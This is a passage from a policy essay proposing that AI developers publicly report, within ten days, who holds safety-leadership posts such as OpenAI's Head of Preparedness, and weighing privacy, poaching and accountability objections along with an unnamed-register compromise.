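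A rule that applied only to posts in a developer's framework would reward companies for writing vague frameworks. OpenAI's legal framework gives its Head of Preparedness no duty except possibly proposing updates, so such a rule might not have covered that post. The airline rule avoids this problem by requiring airlines to fill each position. A rule for AI could require each developer to name at least one person for every function, even if the same person performs two.

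The deadline should run from the day the person starts or stops doing the job. Under SB 53 and the EU code, it runs from a change to a document, so a vacancy can go unreported under either. Ten days seems long enough to fill in a form. The rule would also have to cover gradual handovers and leave. A limit on how long someone else can do the job without a report, perhaps four weeks, would deal with both.

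The notice could be short: the function, the old and new holders, the dates, whether the new holder is interim, and what other jobs they have. If the company has abolished the post, the notice should list who now does each part of the work. It needn't give the reason for the change, because companies tend to describe departures generously and an honest reason could be hurtful or private.

A regulator would then have to publish the notices, because even a good duty to notify, like the airline rule, can leave the public uninformed. In California, the Office of Emergency Services already receives developers' incident reports and could run a simple online register. Someone would also need the power to penalise companies that file late.

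At OpenAI, a 10-day rule would have made little difference to how soon the public learned of Aleksander Mądry's removal in 2024 or Johannes Heidecke's exit in 2026, because reporters uncovered both within about a week. It would have revealed Sandhini Agarwal's appointment to lead the Safety Advisory Group roughly seven weeks sooner, and Candela's departure about 10 days sooner. It would have helped most with the vacancy Candela left. The public would have known in early April 2025, rather than late December, that nobody held the post or that OpenAI had abolished it.

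A filing requirement would have made the disputed events of July 2026 public only a few days sooner. But OpenAI would have had to state in a filing by 10 August whether Dylan Scandinaro's old post was filled, vacant or abolished. Readers would then have known who was doing the work, even if the Financial Times and OpenAI still argued about whether the company had "disbanded" a team.

### Would naming people do harm?

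Some safety staff have good reason to keep their names off a government list. Their subject angers and frightens people, and in November 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a threat against its offices. The person who leads work on biological weapons might also interest a foreign intelligence service.

But Britain publishes the names and functions, though not the home addresses, of many thousands of senior financial staff, including people who report customers for money laundering. Most of the AI staff a rule would cover are already publicly known, some because their companies announced them. The privacy argument is much stronger for more junior staff, and it supports keeping the list short and exempting people who face a specific threat.

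Developers might also object to a register because it would make it slightly easier for rivals to poach their staff. A competitor could see when a team had lost its leader and approach the rest of the team that week. But AI companies already know who their rivals' senior researchers are, and OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic without a register. Listed companies have put up with the same disadvantage for their finance chiefs for decades.

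A harder problem is that the named person may not be the one who decides. OpenAI's chief executive can delegate the final decision on a release, and a company that dislikes scrutiny could register a compliance lawyer while somebody else approves the models. Outsiders would then have a record of the wrong person, which might be worse than being aware that they don't know who decides.

British regulators deal with this by requiring a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, which they can use against that manager if something goes wrong. The statements aren't public, and they work partly because regulators can punish individuals. AI developers face nothing comparable. A simpler check would be to require each model's transparency report to state who approved the release. If the register listed one person and the reports kept listing another, a journalist could ask why.

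A duty to report vacancies could also make a company slower to remove someone who is bad at the job. A company that expects awkward headlines about an empty post may keep a head of safety who has lost the team's confidence until it finds a successor, or rush to appoint someone unsuitable. There is no good evidence on how often this would happen with AI developers. Allowing interim holders would reduce the pressure, since the company could remove a poor leader at once and report an interim replacement. Not requiring reasons would also help, because the filing would look the same for a dismissal as for a promotion.

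This objection has some merit, but secrecy has a similar drawback, because a company has less reason to fill a post quickly if it can leave the post empty without anyone noticing.

### Notice without a name

A developer could answer several of these objections by publishing the status of each post but not the holder's name. The entry for OpenAI in May 2025 might have read "Head of Preparedness: vacant since March 2025". Anthropic's might read "Responsible Scaling Officer: filled since October 2024; holder also has a senior research role". The regulator would receive the names privately, much as data protection authorities do.

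Any developer could add a dated line for each post to the web page that carries its framework, without permission from a legislature. This would reveal all three kinds of change, since a new start date would mean a replacement and the company would have to mark a post as vacant or abolished. It would expose nobody to harassment and be of little use to recruiters.

Outsiders would find an unnamed entry much harder to check. When a company gives a name, a reporter can compare it with a LinkedIn profile, call the person, or notice that they have just joined a rival, but nobody outside the company can do this with "filled since October 2024". An unnamed entry also doesn't show whether the holder owns $20 billion of the company's shares, unless the form asks about financial interests.

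A sensible compromise would be to name the one or two people who can approve or block a release, and to disclose only whether the posts below them are filled. People with that much authority over a dangerous technology can reasonably expect to be publicly known, as the compliance head of a small British bank already is. The leader of a testing team has a better claim to privacy, and the public mainly needs to know that someone is doing that job.
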